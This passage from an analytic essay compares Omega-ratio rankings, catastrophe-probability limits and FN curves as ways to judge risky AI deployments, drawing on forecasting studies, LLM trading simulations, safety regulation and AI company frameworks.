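| Professional forecasters | 25% | 2.38 | 0.21 |
| Hemisphere neural network | 22% | 3.01 | 1.14 |
| LGB+ | 19% | 2.53 | 0.76 |
| Kernel ridge regression | −5% | 0.79 | 1.59 |
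| TabPFN | −5% | 0.87 | 0.50 |

(Ridge regression is a linear method, and the kernel version can also fit curves. TabPFN is a foundation model that learned from millions of artificial data tables. The hemisphere network processes groups of inputs, such as commodity prices, separately. LGB+ combines decision trees with linear corrections.)

For GDP, kernel ridge regression ranks first by either measure. Omega moves the professionals from fourth to second and the neural network from second to fifth. The professionals improved on the benchmark slightly less than the network did, but their bad quarters were much milder.

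The longer GDP forecasts show the same pattern. Two quarters ahead, the professionals and a model built from many decision trees both improved on the benchmark by 13%, but the professionals had an Omega of 2.95 and the model 2.02. Four quarters ahead, TabPFN had the largest average improvement, 16%, but its Omega of 2.51 was below the professionals' 3.65, which was the highest.

For forecasts of inflation one quarter ahead, the professionals fall from first place to third when ranked by Omega. At two and four quarters ahead, they rank first by both measures.

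These distinctions are useful because someone choosing between two forecasters with the same average error would probably want the one whose failures are smaller. But the result also depends on how errors are measured. When Goulet Coulombe used absolute errors instead of squared ones, ridge regression had the best Omega for GDP one quarter ahead, and the professionals had the best for inflation.

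The last column is more worrying for anyone who wants to use Omega to choose a system, because high earlier scores were a poor guide to what came next. All five GDP forecasters had an Omega above 2 over the 51 quarters before the pandemic, but only ridge regression stayed above 1 afterwards. LGB+ had the highest Omega in the earlier period, 14.3, for forecasting unemployment two quarters ahead, but its Omega in the later period was 0.24. The later figures rest on only 13 to 17 quarters, and Goulet Coulombe treats them as suggestive.

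Goulet Coulombe also left out 2020 so that the pandemic shock would not distort the estimates. This is reasonable for studying ordinary forecasting, but a study of catastrophic failure that did the same would omit the most important year.

### When Omega and the average agree

Goulet Coulombe also applied Omega across many forecasting problems instead of over time. The data came from the M4 competition, in which researchers forecast thousands of data series. For the 48,000 monthly series, the winning method reduced a standard measure of error by an average of 11.6% and had an Omega of 1.56. Ranking the 15 methods by Omega gave the same order as ranking them by average improvement.

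The average improvements determine the ranking because the methods' losses were so similar. Omega equals 1 plus the ratio of average improvement to expected shortfall, so each method's shortfall can be calculated from its Omega and average improvement. Across the 15 methods, the shortfalls range only from about 21 to 25 percentage points, while the average improvements range from 4.8% to 11.6%. With a second measure of error, the order changed slightly.

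The shortfalls of the three deployment options differ far more, which is why Omega and the mean rank them differently.

In another comparison, which covered five economic quantities, two forecasting horizons and two periods, the Omega ranking of two models reversed when the scoring changed. For forecasts of a single number, a tree-based method called BART had an average improvement of 10.6% and an Omega of 2.4, while the hemisphere network had 11.8% and 2.1. Goulet Coulombe then scored the probabilities that each model gave to the whole range of outcomes, using a score that heavily penalises a model for giving the actual outcome almost no probability. BART's Omega fell to 0.4, and the network's was 2.4. Testing only single-number forecasts would not have revealed BART's overconfidence, however the analyst summarised the results.

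### AI trading agents

*LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) had eight language models trade options in a simulation of the 2025 markets. It reported each model's profit factor, which traders usually define as total profits divided by total losses. Defined this way, the profit factor is Omega with a threshold of 0, calculated from a trading record.

In one task, eight models bet on share prices around companies' earnings announcements. Seven had a profit factor below 1. The eighth, GPT-5.6-Terra, scored 1.16 because a few large wins outweighed many small losses. It made money in only 42% of cases, and its median return was negative. Its average return was 0.4%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.1% to almost 2%, so its profit may have been luck.

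The other task used options that expire on the same day. MiniMax-M3, which had the worst profit factor on earnings announcements (0.54), had the best here (1.18). It and GPT-OSS-120B had the same average return, 0.14%, but GPT-OSS-120B's profit factor was only 1.05 because its gains and losses were both larger. All three profitable models lost money on average when Luo and colleagues assumed more realistic trading costs.

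The profit factor separated two agents with the same average, but the ranking changed from task to task, and each model's score included only its own trading results. A ranking of deployments would also have to include harm to other people.

### Building a portfolio to maximise Omega

Choosing among existing options is a fairly easy test of Omega, but optimisation is a harder one because a computer searches thousands of combinations for the highest score and will find any weakness in the score.

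Caporin and colleagues give an example with two simulated funds. One had an average annual return of 9.96% and a standard deviation of 6.44%. The other had an average of 10.44% and a standard deviation of 12.29%. With a threshold of 10%, the portfolio with the highest Omega was invested entirely in the second fund, which had almost twice the volatility of the first and returned about half a percentage point more a year.

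This result occurred because the threshold was above the first fund's mean return, and Omega can increase with risk when the threshold is above the mean. If both funds' returns follow bell curves and the threshold is the riskless return of 2%, the first fund has an Omega of about 25 and the second about 6.

On real data, the optimiser behaved more sensibly. Caporin and colleagues combined five indices using monthly returns from 1997 to 2007. With a threshold of 0, the portfolio with the highest Omega looked much like two conventional ones:

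| Portfolio | Hedge funds | Bonds | Shares | Commodities | Convertible bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Omega | 32% | 60% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| Highest Sharpe ratio | 28% | 66% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Lowest standard deviation | 27% | 67% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

They then repeated the exercise as an investor would have to, using the previous two years of data to choose a portfolio each month. From 1999 to 2007, the Omega portfolio earned less than the Sharpe portfolio. A threshold of 10% produced higher returns and much more risk. In these tests, Omega added little to the older methods. The data end in August 2007, before the worst of the financial crisis, so they don't show whether Omega would have protected investors in a crash.

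Part of the difficulty is noise. In *Giving the Omega ratio a new lease of life*, an article on Risk.net, Alexander Passow explains that with a hundred data points, an optimiser can fit a portfolio to their accidental details. Passow suggests first fitting a smooth curve to the data, with four parameters that capture the mean, spread, lopsidedness and heaviness of the tails. This should reduce the noise, but it can't supply a catastrophe that is missing from the data.

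### Scores without a limit

An optimiser may also find a portfolio with no losses in the data. Keating and Shadwick mix two assets that tend to move in opposite directions. No mixture with between 35% and 65% of the first asset lost money in their data, so all of these mixtures have an infinite Omega at a threshold of 0. They choose the one with the highest average return and describe this as choosing among "free lunches". That description fits the past returns, but the next return could still be a loss.

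The problem can arise even when the investor knows every probability. According to Caporin and colleagues, Biagini and Pınar (2013) called the best gain-loss ratio a poor performance measure because it is infinite in many standard models of financial markets. Klar and Müller mention research in which the highest possible Omega is infinite at some thresholds.

Suppose, for example, that insurance paying $1 in a crash costs 4 cents, although a crash has only a 1% chance, and that a contract paying $1 in a boom costs half a cent and also has a 1% chance of paying. An investor who sells 25 of the insurance contracts raises $1 and has an expected loss of 25 cents. Spending that $1 on 200 boom contracts brings an expected gain of $2. The investor has put in no money, and the ratio of expected gain to expected loss is 8.

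In the standard models, insurance against a crash becomes more overpriced, relative to the crash's probability, as the crash becomes more extreme, while contracts on booms become more underpriced as the boom becomes more extreme. The investor can therefore keep raising the ratio by selling insurance against ever more extreme crashes and buying contracts on ever more extreme booms, so no best portfolio exists. Trying to maximise Omega in such a market would mean taking on the disaster risk that a risk measure is supposed to discourage.

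Caporin and colleagues note that the best ratio is finite if only a limited number of outcomes are allowed, but it then depends heavily on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. They report that Voelzke (2015) proposed a modified ratio to avoid this.

### Raising the score without improving the option

Omega resists one kind of manipulation that works on the Sharpe ratio. In Klar and Müller's example, an investor who can sell the chance of a return above 3 raises their Sharpe ratio from 2 to 2.21 by giving that chance away. Doing so can only reduce the return, and it can never raise Omega.

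But if the investor sells it for 0.05, less than its average value of 0.083, the average return falls while Omega at a threshold of 1 rises from 13.0 to 13.8. The payment slightly improves every bad outcome, and at this threshold that raises Omega more than the lost gains lower it. A cautious investor might prefer the deal on its merits, but a fund manager might also make it just to get a better score.

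An AI developer trying to maximise Omega could make a more dangerous choice, preferring a deployment with a small risk of catastrophe to one without it. The altered version of Restricted, which has a one in a million chance of losing $500 billion, ties with the original. If the catastrophe cost $400 billion instead, the expected shortfall would be a fifth smaller and Omega would rise from 76 to 95, so the developer would choose the altered version. Such an option might arise from automating a check that used to prevent disasters but caused frequent, costly delays. Average profit would also rise slightly, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

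Developers could also manipulate a score by changing the size of a release partway through. Caporin and colleagues cite a 2007 paper by Goetzmann, Ingersoll and two co-authors for the point that managers can manipulate volatility. An Omega calculated from a record of results can be manipulated too.

Suppose a deployment has no real advantage and is expected to gain $10 million and lose $10 million every six months. By luck, it gains $12 million and loses $8 million in the first half of the year. If the second half goes as expected, the year's Omega will be 22/18, or 1.22. If the developer instead shrinks the release to a tenth of its size for the second half, the year's Omega will be 13/9, or 1.44.

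Now suppose the first half goes badly, with gains of $8 million and losses of $12 million. If the release stays the same size, the year's Omega will be 18/22, or 0.82. If the developer makes it ten times larger for the second half, the year's Omega will be 108/112, or 0.96. In both cases the developer gets a better score without improving the system, and after a bad first half it does so by expanding the deployment that did badly. Fixing the size in advance, or scoring each period separately, would prevent this.

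### Fewer mistakes but worse quarters

A better average can hide a worse tail even when nobody manipulates anything. In the essay *The Flattening*, Cambridge mathematics student Hatmi (2026) argues that this could happen to companies that adopt AI. In a simulation that Hatmi calls "a stress test, not a forecast", average errors fall by 38%, but losses in the worst quarters rise by 56%.

The argument is that AI makes people's mistakes more alike. If employees work independently, one person's error is usually not repeated by everyone else. If they all follow the same AI system, they tend to be wrong at the same time. For n decisions, each with a probability p of error and an average correlation ρ between errors, the variance of the total number of errors is

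n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Suppose a company makes 200 decisions, each with an independent 10% chance of error. It makes 20 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 4. If AI reduces the chance of error to 6% but raises the correlation between errors to 0.1, the average falls to 12 and the standard deviation rises to about 15.

Hatmi's simulated company has 200 employees. In 92% of quarters, conditions are normal and the AI is reliable over a wide range of tasks. In the other 8%, an outside shock hits the company while the AI is reliable over a narrower range. The worst-quarter figure is the loss that the company exceeds in only 1% of quarters. It rises by 56%, or by 94% after adjusting for the extra work that employees get through with AI.

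Hatmi cites some evidence for the mechanism, an experiment with 1,372 people in which about 80% followed an AI's advice when it was wrong. But the size of the effect depends on the simulation's assumptions, especially that the AI becomes unreliable at the same moment as the shock. Hatmi acknowledges that no one has directly measured the link between hiring similar people and correlated errors in real companies. The simulation shows that the average and the tail can move in opposite directions, but not how often they do.

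It also offers a possible remedy. When employees had to record their own judgement before consulting the AI, the 94% increase fell to 39%, but output also fell, from 25% to 10% above the level without AI. A company that looked only at average output would see this safeguard only as a loss.

Hatmi does not calculate Omega, but a simplified version of the example shows that Omega could favour either choice, depending on the threshold. Suppose a company loses 800 every quarter without AI. With AI, it loses 420 in 92% of quarters and 1,400 in the rest, an average of about 500. If the threshold is a loss of 700, Omega is 4.6 with AI and 0 without it. If the threshold is a loss of 1,000, Omega is 16.7 with AI and infinite without it.

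## Setting a limit on catastrophe before ranking

A company doesn't have to rely on a score to deal with catastrophe. It can first discard every deployment option that carries too much risk, then rank the rest by Omega, the mean or any other measure. The first step needs a risk threshold, a stated limit on the probability or expected size of a harm. (This is separate from τ, the threshold between gains and losses.)

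Suppose the limit is a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for any loss above $1 billion. Broad's catastrophe has ten times that probability, so the company discards Broad. Hardened passes at 1 in a million, and so does Restricted, which has no catastrophe. With τ at 0, Hardened then ranks first, with an Omega of 327 to Restricted's 76. If the limit were 1 in 10 million, Hardened would fail too, leaving only Restricted.

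Omega already ranked Hardened first, so the looser limit doesn't change the winner. The limit matters more if the safeguards behind Hardened are unavailable and the company must choose between Broad and Restricted. Omega ranks Broad above Restricted when τ is raised to 30, and the mean also favours Broad. The limit excludes Broad whatever the value of τ and however the company ranks the remaining deployments.

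Safety regulators have long worked in roughly this order. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a guide to how Britain's Health and Safety Executive makes decisions, divides risks into three regions. Above an upper limit, a risk is normally unacceptable "whatever the level of benefits". Below a lower limit, regulators usually require no further reduction. Between the two, people may take a risk for its benefits, provided they keep it as low as reasonably practicable. For a member of the public, the upper limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year and the lower limit is 1 in a million.

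### Limits on probability, expected harm and CVaR

The table compares three quantities a company might limit, with amounts in millions of dollars. It includes the altered version of Restricted, which has a one in a million chance of losing $500 billion.

| Option | Yearly probability of losing over $1 billion | Expected loss a year | Average over the worst 1% of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1 in 10,000 | 10.2 | −1,010 |
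| Restricted | 0 | 0.5 | −10 |
| Altered Restricted | 1 in a million | 0.5 | −50 |
| Hardened | 1 in a million | 0.3 | −20 |

A probability limit of 1 in 100,000, an expected-loss limit of $1 million and a CVaR limit of −$100 million would each exclude Broad and keep the other three. The limits differ in which other deployments they would allow.

The probability limit allows a catastrophe of any size if it is rare enough. A deployment with a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $50 trillion a year would pass, although its expected annual loss of $500 million is about fifty times Broad's. A deployment that loses $900 million every other year would also pass. But this limit requires much less pricing than Omega does, because Broad fails whether its catastrophe costs $2 billion or $2 trillion.

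A limit on expected loss would stop both of those deployments. But, like Omega, it allows a catastrophe of any size if the probability is low enough. A one in a billion chance of losing $100 trillion adds $100,000 a year to the expected loss, the same as Hardened's catastrophe. Tightening the limit to $400,000 a year would also backfire, because the company would discard Restricted, which never loses more than $10 million, and keep Hardened. The company could avoid this by counting only losses above $1 billion.

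A CVaR limit depends heavily on the fraction of years in the average. At the worst 1% of years, it works much like a limit on expected loss for these options. At 5%, profits from good years can hide the catastrophe, as they did for Hardened. Broad averages −$144 million over its worst 5% of years, but if its good years earned $340 million instead of $100 million, that average would rise to just above zero, even though the catastrophe would be just as large and just as likely.

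A company could set several limits at once. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an online textbook, describes how Dutch engineers work out an acceptable probability of flooding. They calculate one limit from the risk to each resident, another from the risk of mass deaths and a third from the costs and benefits of stronger defences, then adopt the strictest.

The company must also decide what each limit covers. Otherwise a developer could get Broad past a limit by splitting it into pilots, as it could with a negative τ. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a real example of setting a limit's scope. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic releases and blast. The industry replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which kept the total permitted risk about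 the same.

### Frequency-number limits

A limit on each person's risk would not rule out Broad. Suppose its catastrophe would kill ten thousand people picked at random from the world's eight billion. Each person's chance of dying that way would be about 1 in 8 billion a year, far below HSE's one in a million.

TU Delft illustrates the gap with a car that has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a death through a technical failure. If 1,000 people own one, the cars cause about one death a century, but if 10 million people do, they cause about 100 deaths a year, even though each owner's risk is the same.

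Regulators therefore also limit accidents that kill many people at once. A frequency-number curve, or FN curve, shows how often a hazard is likely to kill N or more people in one accident, for every N. The limit is a line that the curve should not cross:

frequency of accidents with N or more deaths ≤ C / N^α

C is the permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least one person. The exponent α is the slope of the line when both axes are logarithmic. An accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer if the slope is 1, and a hundred times rarer if it is 2.

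HSE gives one point on such a line. For a single large industrial site, it regards accidents that kill 50 people or more as intolerable if they are likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The table compares lines through that point at two slopes with the Dutch limit for industrial sites, which has a C of 1 in 1,000 and a slope of 2.

| Deaths in one accident | British point, slope 1 | British point, slope 2 | Dutch limit |
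|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 250 million |
| 10,000 or more | 1 in a million | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 100 billion |

If the catastrophe means ten thousand deaths and the ordinary bad years cost only money, Hardened lies exactly on the first line and Broad is a hundred times above it. By the Dutch limit, Hardened's catastrophe is 100,000 times too likely. (Neither regulator designed these limits for AI. HSE warns that its figure may not suit even a burst dam, and Dutch authorities treat theirs as a reference point that they may exceed if they give reasons.)

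Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries. Regulators' figures vary so much partly because they are derived in different ways. HSE based its figure on the risk from the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. Maritime regulators used airline revenues and safety records to estimate how much benefit should outweigh one death, then applied that ratio to shipping. Revenue would be a poor guide for AI, because much of the benefit of a scientific discovery may never reach the company whose system helped make it.

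### What a steeper slope implies

With a slope of 2, one accident that kills 500 people counts as much as a hundred accidents that kill 50 each, although the hundred accidents kill ten times as many people in total. Like the power in a lower partial moment, the slope sets how much more heavily larger losses count.

In *F-N Criterion lines*, Høj converts this extra weight into money, valuing one death at 7 million Swiss francs. With a slope of 2, an accident that kills 100 people counts as 70 billion francs instead of 700 million. With a slope of 3, an accident that kills 1,000 counts as 7,000 trillion francs, more than seventy times the world's annual output. Høj recommends adding the indirect damage from large accidents to the total instead of weighting deaths this way.

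Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object to FN-lines of any slope. They first argue that the lines can give unreasonable results, because whether a hazard passes depends only on the point where its curve comes closest to the limit or exceeds it most. Høj compares two hazards that both just meet the same limit with a slope of 1. One has accidents of a single size and causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year. The other's curve touches the line at every number of deaths, and it causes an average of 0.075 deaths a year, 7.5 times as many.

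Evans and Verlander also argue that the lines are inconsistent. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Høj, 2023) demonstrates this with two plants, each allowed 1/N accidents a year that kill N or more people. The first plant kills 10 people once every ten years, and the second kills 100 once every hundred years, so both are exactly at their limit. A regulator who treats them as one system would allow 2/N. Together the plants have 0.11 accidents a year that kill 10 or more, which is only 55% of the 0.2 allowed. Both plants could have 80% more accidents and still pass as one system, though each would fail separately.

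This inconsistency comes from checking many points along a line. It doesn't affect a limit at a single point, such as 1 in 100,000 for any loss above $1 billion, because two deployments exactly at that limit would together be at the limit for the pair. But using a single point strengthens the first objection, since the company ignores even more of the distribution.

Evans and Verlander would minimise average harm instead. That avoids the inconsistency, but it lets a small group bear a very high risk if the average is low. Dutch policy uses both approaches. According to the thesis *How safe is safe enough?*, the country's industrial limits give extra weight to large death tolls, while the cost-benefit analyses for its flood defences count every death equally.

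### How AI governance uses limits

In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues argue that AI companies should define similar limits based on how likely and how severe a harm is. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide later that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Measuring risks in a common unit also helps a company avoid spending heavily on one danger while neglecting another that is just as serious.

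They do not think companies should use the limits as a strict rule yet, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safety measures. Suppose analysts estimate that a model able to carry out a whole cyberattack unaided would have a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of causing a loss above $1 billion if anyone could use it, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance if only vetted customers could. With a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, the company would require vetting for any model with that ability. Testers would then only have to find out whether a new model has the ability.

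The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes close to the first half of the two-step rule. Signatories must specify criteria for acceptable risk and compare each model with them. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must define measurable risk tiers in advance and may release a model only if all its systemic risks are acceptable. But each company decides how much risk is acceptable, so two signatories could reach opposite decisions about Broad without either breaking the code.

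California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) sets a threshold for severity but not for probability. Its definition of catastrophic risk uses the cut-offs of 50 people and $1 billion, but describes the risk only as "foreseeable and material". According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the harm must also arise from a single incident. That would exclude most of the harm in Anterola and colleagues' cybercrime estimate, which comes from many small crimes. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, large developers must publish how they define and assess their own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

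Company frameworks leave out the probability too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. In results published in December 2025, the highest score for defining how much risk a company would tolerate was Meta's 22%, followed by OpenAI's 16% and xAI's 13%.

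None of the twelve stated its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say how likely such harm could be before it would refuse to release a model. Broad's catastrophe would meet that definition if it killed ten thousand people, but perhaps not if its only harm was $100 billion in damage. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either part of the phrase.

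Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than its policy suggests. Companies may also have revised their policies since. Still, an outsider reading the assessed versions could not have told whether any of the twelve companies would release Broad.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps in policies on cyberattacks. For example, a model reaches Amazon's critical threshold if it would enable a moderately skilled person to find valuable new software flaws and automate attacks on them. That threshold describes what a model can do, but not how often people would use it for attacks or how much damage would follow. Jackson and colleagues conclude that no authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds exists. They want quantitative thresholds, built from networks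 of estimated probabilities that analysts can update as evidence arrives.

### Who gains and who bears the harm

A large enough gain can offset any finite expected loss in Omega, so benefits to customers can make up for danger to strangers. If Broad earned about $791 million in a good year instead of $100 million, its Omega would equal Restricted's 76, but the people who might die in its catastrophe would be in just as much danger. A limit on the probability of catastrophe would rule out Broad however much it earned.

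HSE argues for an upper limit because everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. The limit people set tends to depend on who benefits. TU Delft's figures suggest that people accept a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 100 for mountain climbing, which they choose and enjoy, but only 1 in a million for living near a factory that brings them no benefit. Most people at risk from a badly misused AI system are more like the factory's neighbours, even if some of them also use the system.

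Choosing Restricted over Broad for this protection gives up about $50 million a year on average, even after subtracting the expected cost of the catastrophe. If the extra value came entirely from preventing deaths, valued at $10 million each, about five more people would die each year under the limit. A strict limit ignores those people's complaint, although an average counts it. HSE acknowledges that rights-based limits can rest on unrealistic worst cases and bring benefits at disproportionate cost, but it keeps them because it believes that some risks are too likely or too extreme for society to accept at all.

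The disagreement is over whether a benefit to one person can ever justify putting another in that much danger. Someone who thinks a large enough benefit always can has no reason to set a limit except to guard against bad estimates. Even those who want a limit for other reasons must accept some trade-offs, because once Hardened meets the limit, its customers' gains are again weighed against everyone else's risk. Regulators can restrict these trade-offs further by setting stricter limits for particular groups. American oil and gas facilities, for instance, must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

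### The cliff at the limit

Suppose two versions of Hardened have catastrophe probabilities of 0.99 and 1.01 in 100,000. The first meets the limit and the second doesn't, although their expected harm differs by only $20,000 a year. If only the second is available, the company has to use Restricted instead and gives up about $59 million a year.

A limit also gives a developer no reason to make an option safer once it passes. The ranking in the second step may give one, depending on the score. Cutting the probability of catastrophe from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million reduces expected harm by about $900,000 a year, so a company that ranks by the mean would pay no more than that for the safeguards. The same cut raises Omega from 82 to 327, and a company that ranks by Omega with τ at 0 would pay up to about $28 million a year for it, about thirty times the expected harm prevented.

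Regulators can also make the cutoff less abrupt by setting two limits and requiring further risk reductions between them. HSE lets companies stop reducing risk only when the next safety measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. If "grossly" meant ten times, the developer would have to buy these safeguards at any price up to about $9 million a year. Koessler and colleagues report that critics find this principle vague and think it can stifle innovation.

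Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a limit could require a company to run deeper tests, or to tell its board or a regulator, who might have a veto, instead of leading to an automatic refusal. This makes a small difference in an estimate less decisive, but it brings back the discretion that the limit was meant to remove.

### Limits on a number nobody knows

No feasible test could show that Hardened meets a limit of 1 in 100,000, and the imagined experts' range for its risk went as high as that limit.

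Omega needs the same probabilities, so this is no reason to prefer a ratio. A limit can be less sensitive to errors in them, because an error matters only if it moves an option across the limit. The company would discard Broad unless its true risk turned out to be a tenth of the estimate or less, whereas any change in that probability would change Broad's Omega.

The more serious problem is that a limit gives companies a reason to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate assessors about each step of a disaster. For a biological attack, one group might judge how much a model helps attackers come up with the idea, and another how much it helps them acquire the materials. No single assessor could then easily bring the combined estimate below the limit, though whoever combines the answers still could.

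A safety margin helps protect against honest mistakes in estimating risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the EU code requires a margin to allow for weak tests, safeguards that people might bypass and improvements to a model after its assessment, but companies' frameworks often lack one. With a tenfold margin, an option would need an estimated risk of 1 in 1,000,000 or less to meet a limit of 1 in 100,000, and Hardened would only just pass.

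### Deployments that prevent other disasters

Suppose the world already has a 3 in 10,000 chance each year of a $100 billion cyberattack, and Broad would cut this to 1 in 10,000 by helping defenders find software flaws. Broad would also add its own 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, so the total would fall from 3 to about 2 in 10,000. A company that limits only the harm its own system causes would still discard Broad, leaving the total at 3 in 10,000.

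One remedy is to limit the net change in risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes an established principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a new risk may be acceptable if it comes with equal or greater reductions elsewhere. HSE also allows activities above its upper limit when there are exceptional reasons to keep them. Either approach could admit Broad without counting ordinary profits in its favour, provided that only catastrophes prevented can offset catastrophes caused.

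However, the evidence for prevented disasters and for caused ones is unlikely to be equally good. A developer has an incentive to imagine disasters that its system would prevent, and nobody can observe an attack that didn't happen. A regulator could reasonably demand the same standard of proof for both. The people protected may also differ from the people endangered, in which case the objection about rights applies again.

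Net risk also depends on a baseline, and a developer could choose one that favors it. Stelling and colleagues point out that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies let them consider what competitors are doing. Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another company had already released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If ten developers each add a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an independent catastrophe and treat the other nine as part of the background, all ten pass the limit. Together they create a risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year, the same as Broad's.
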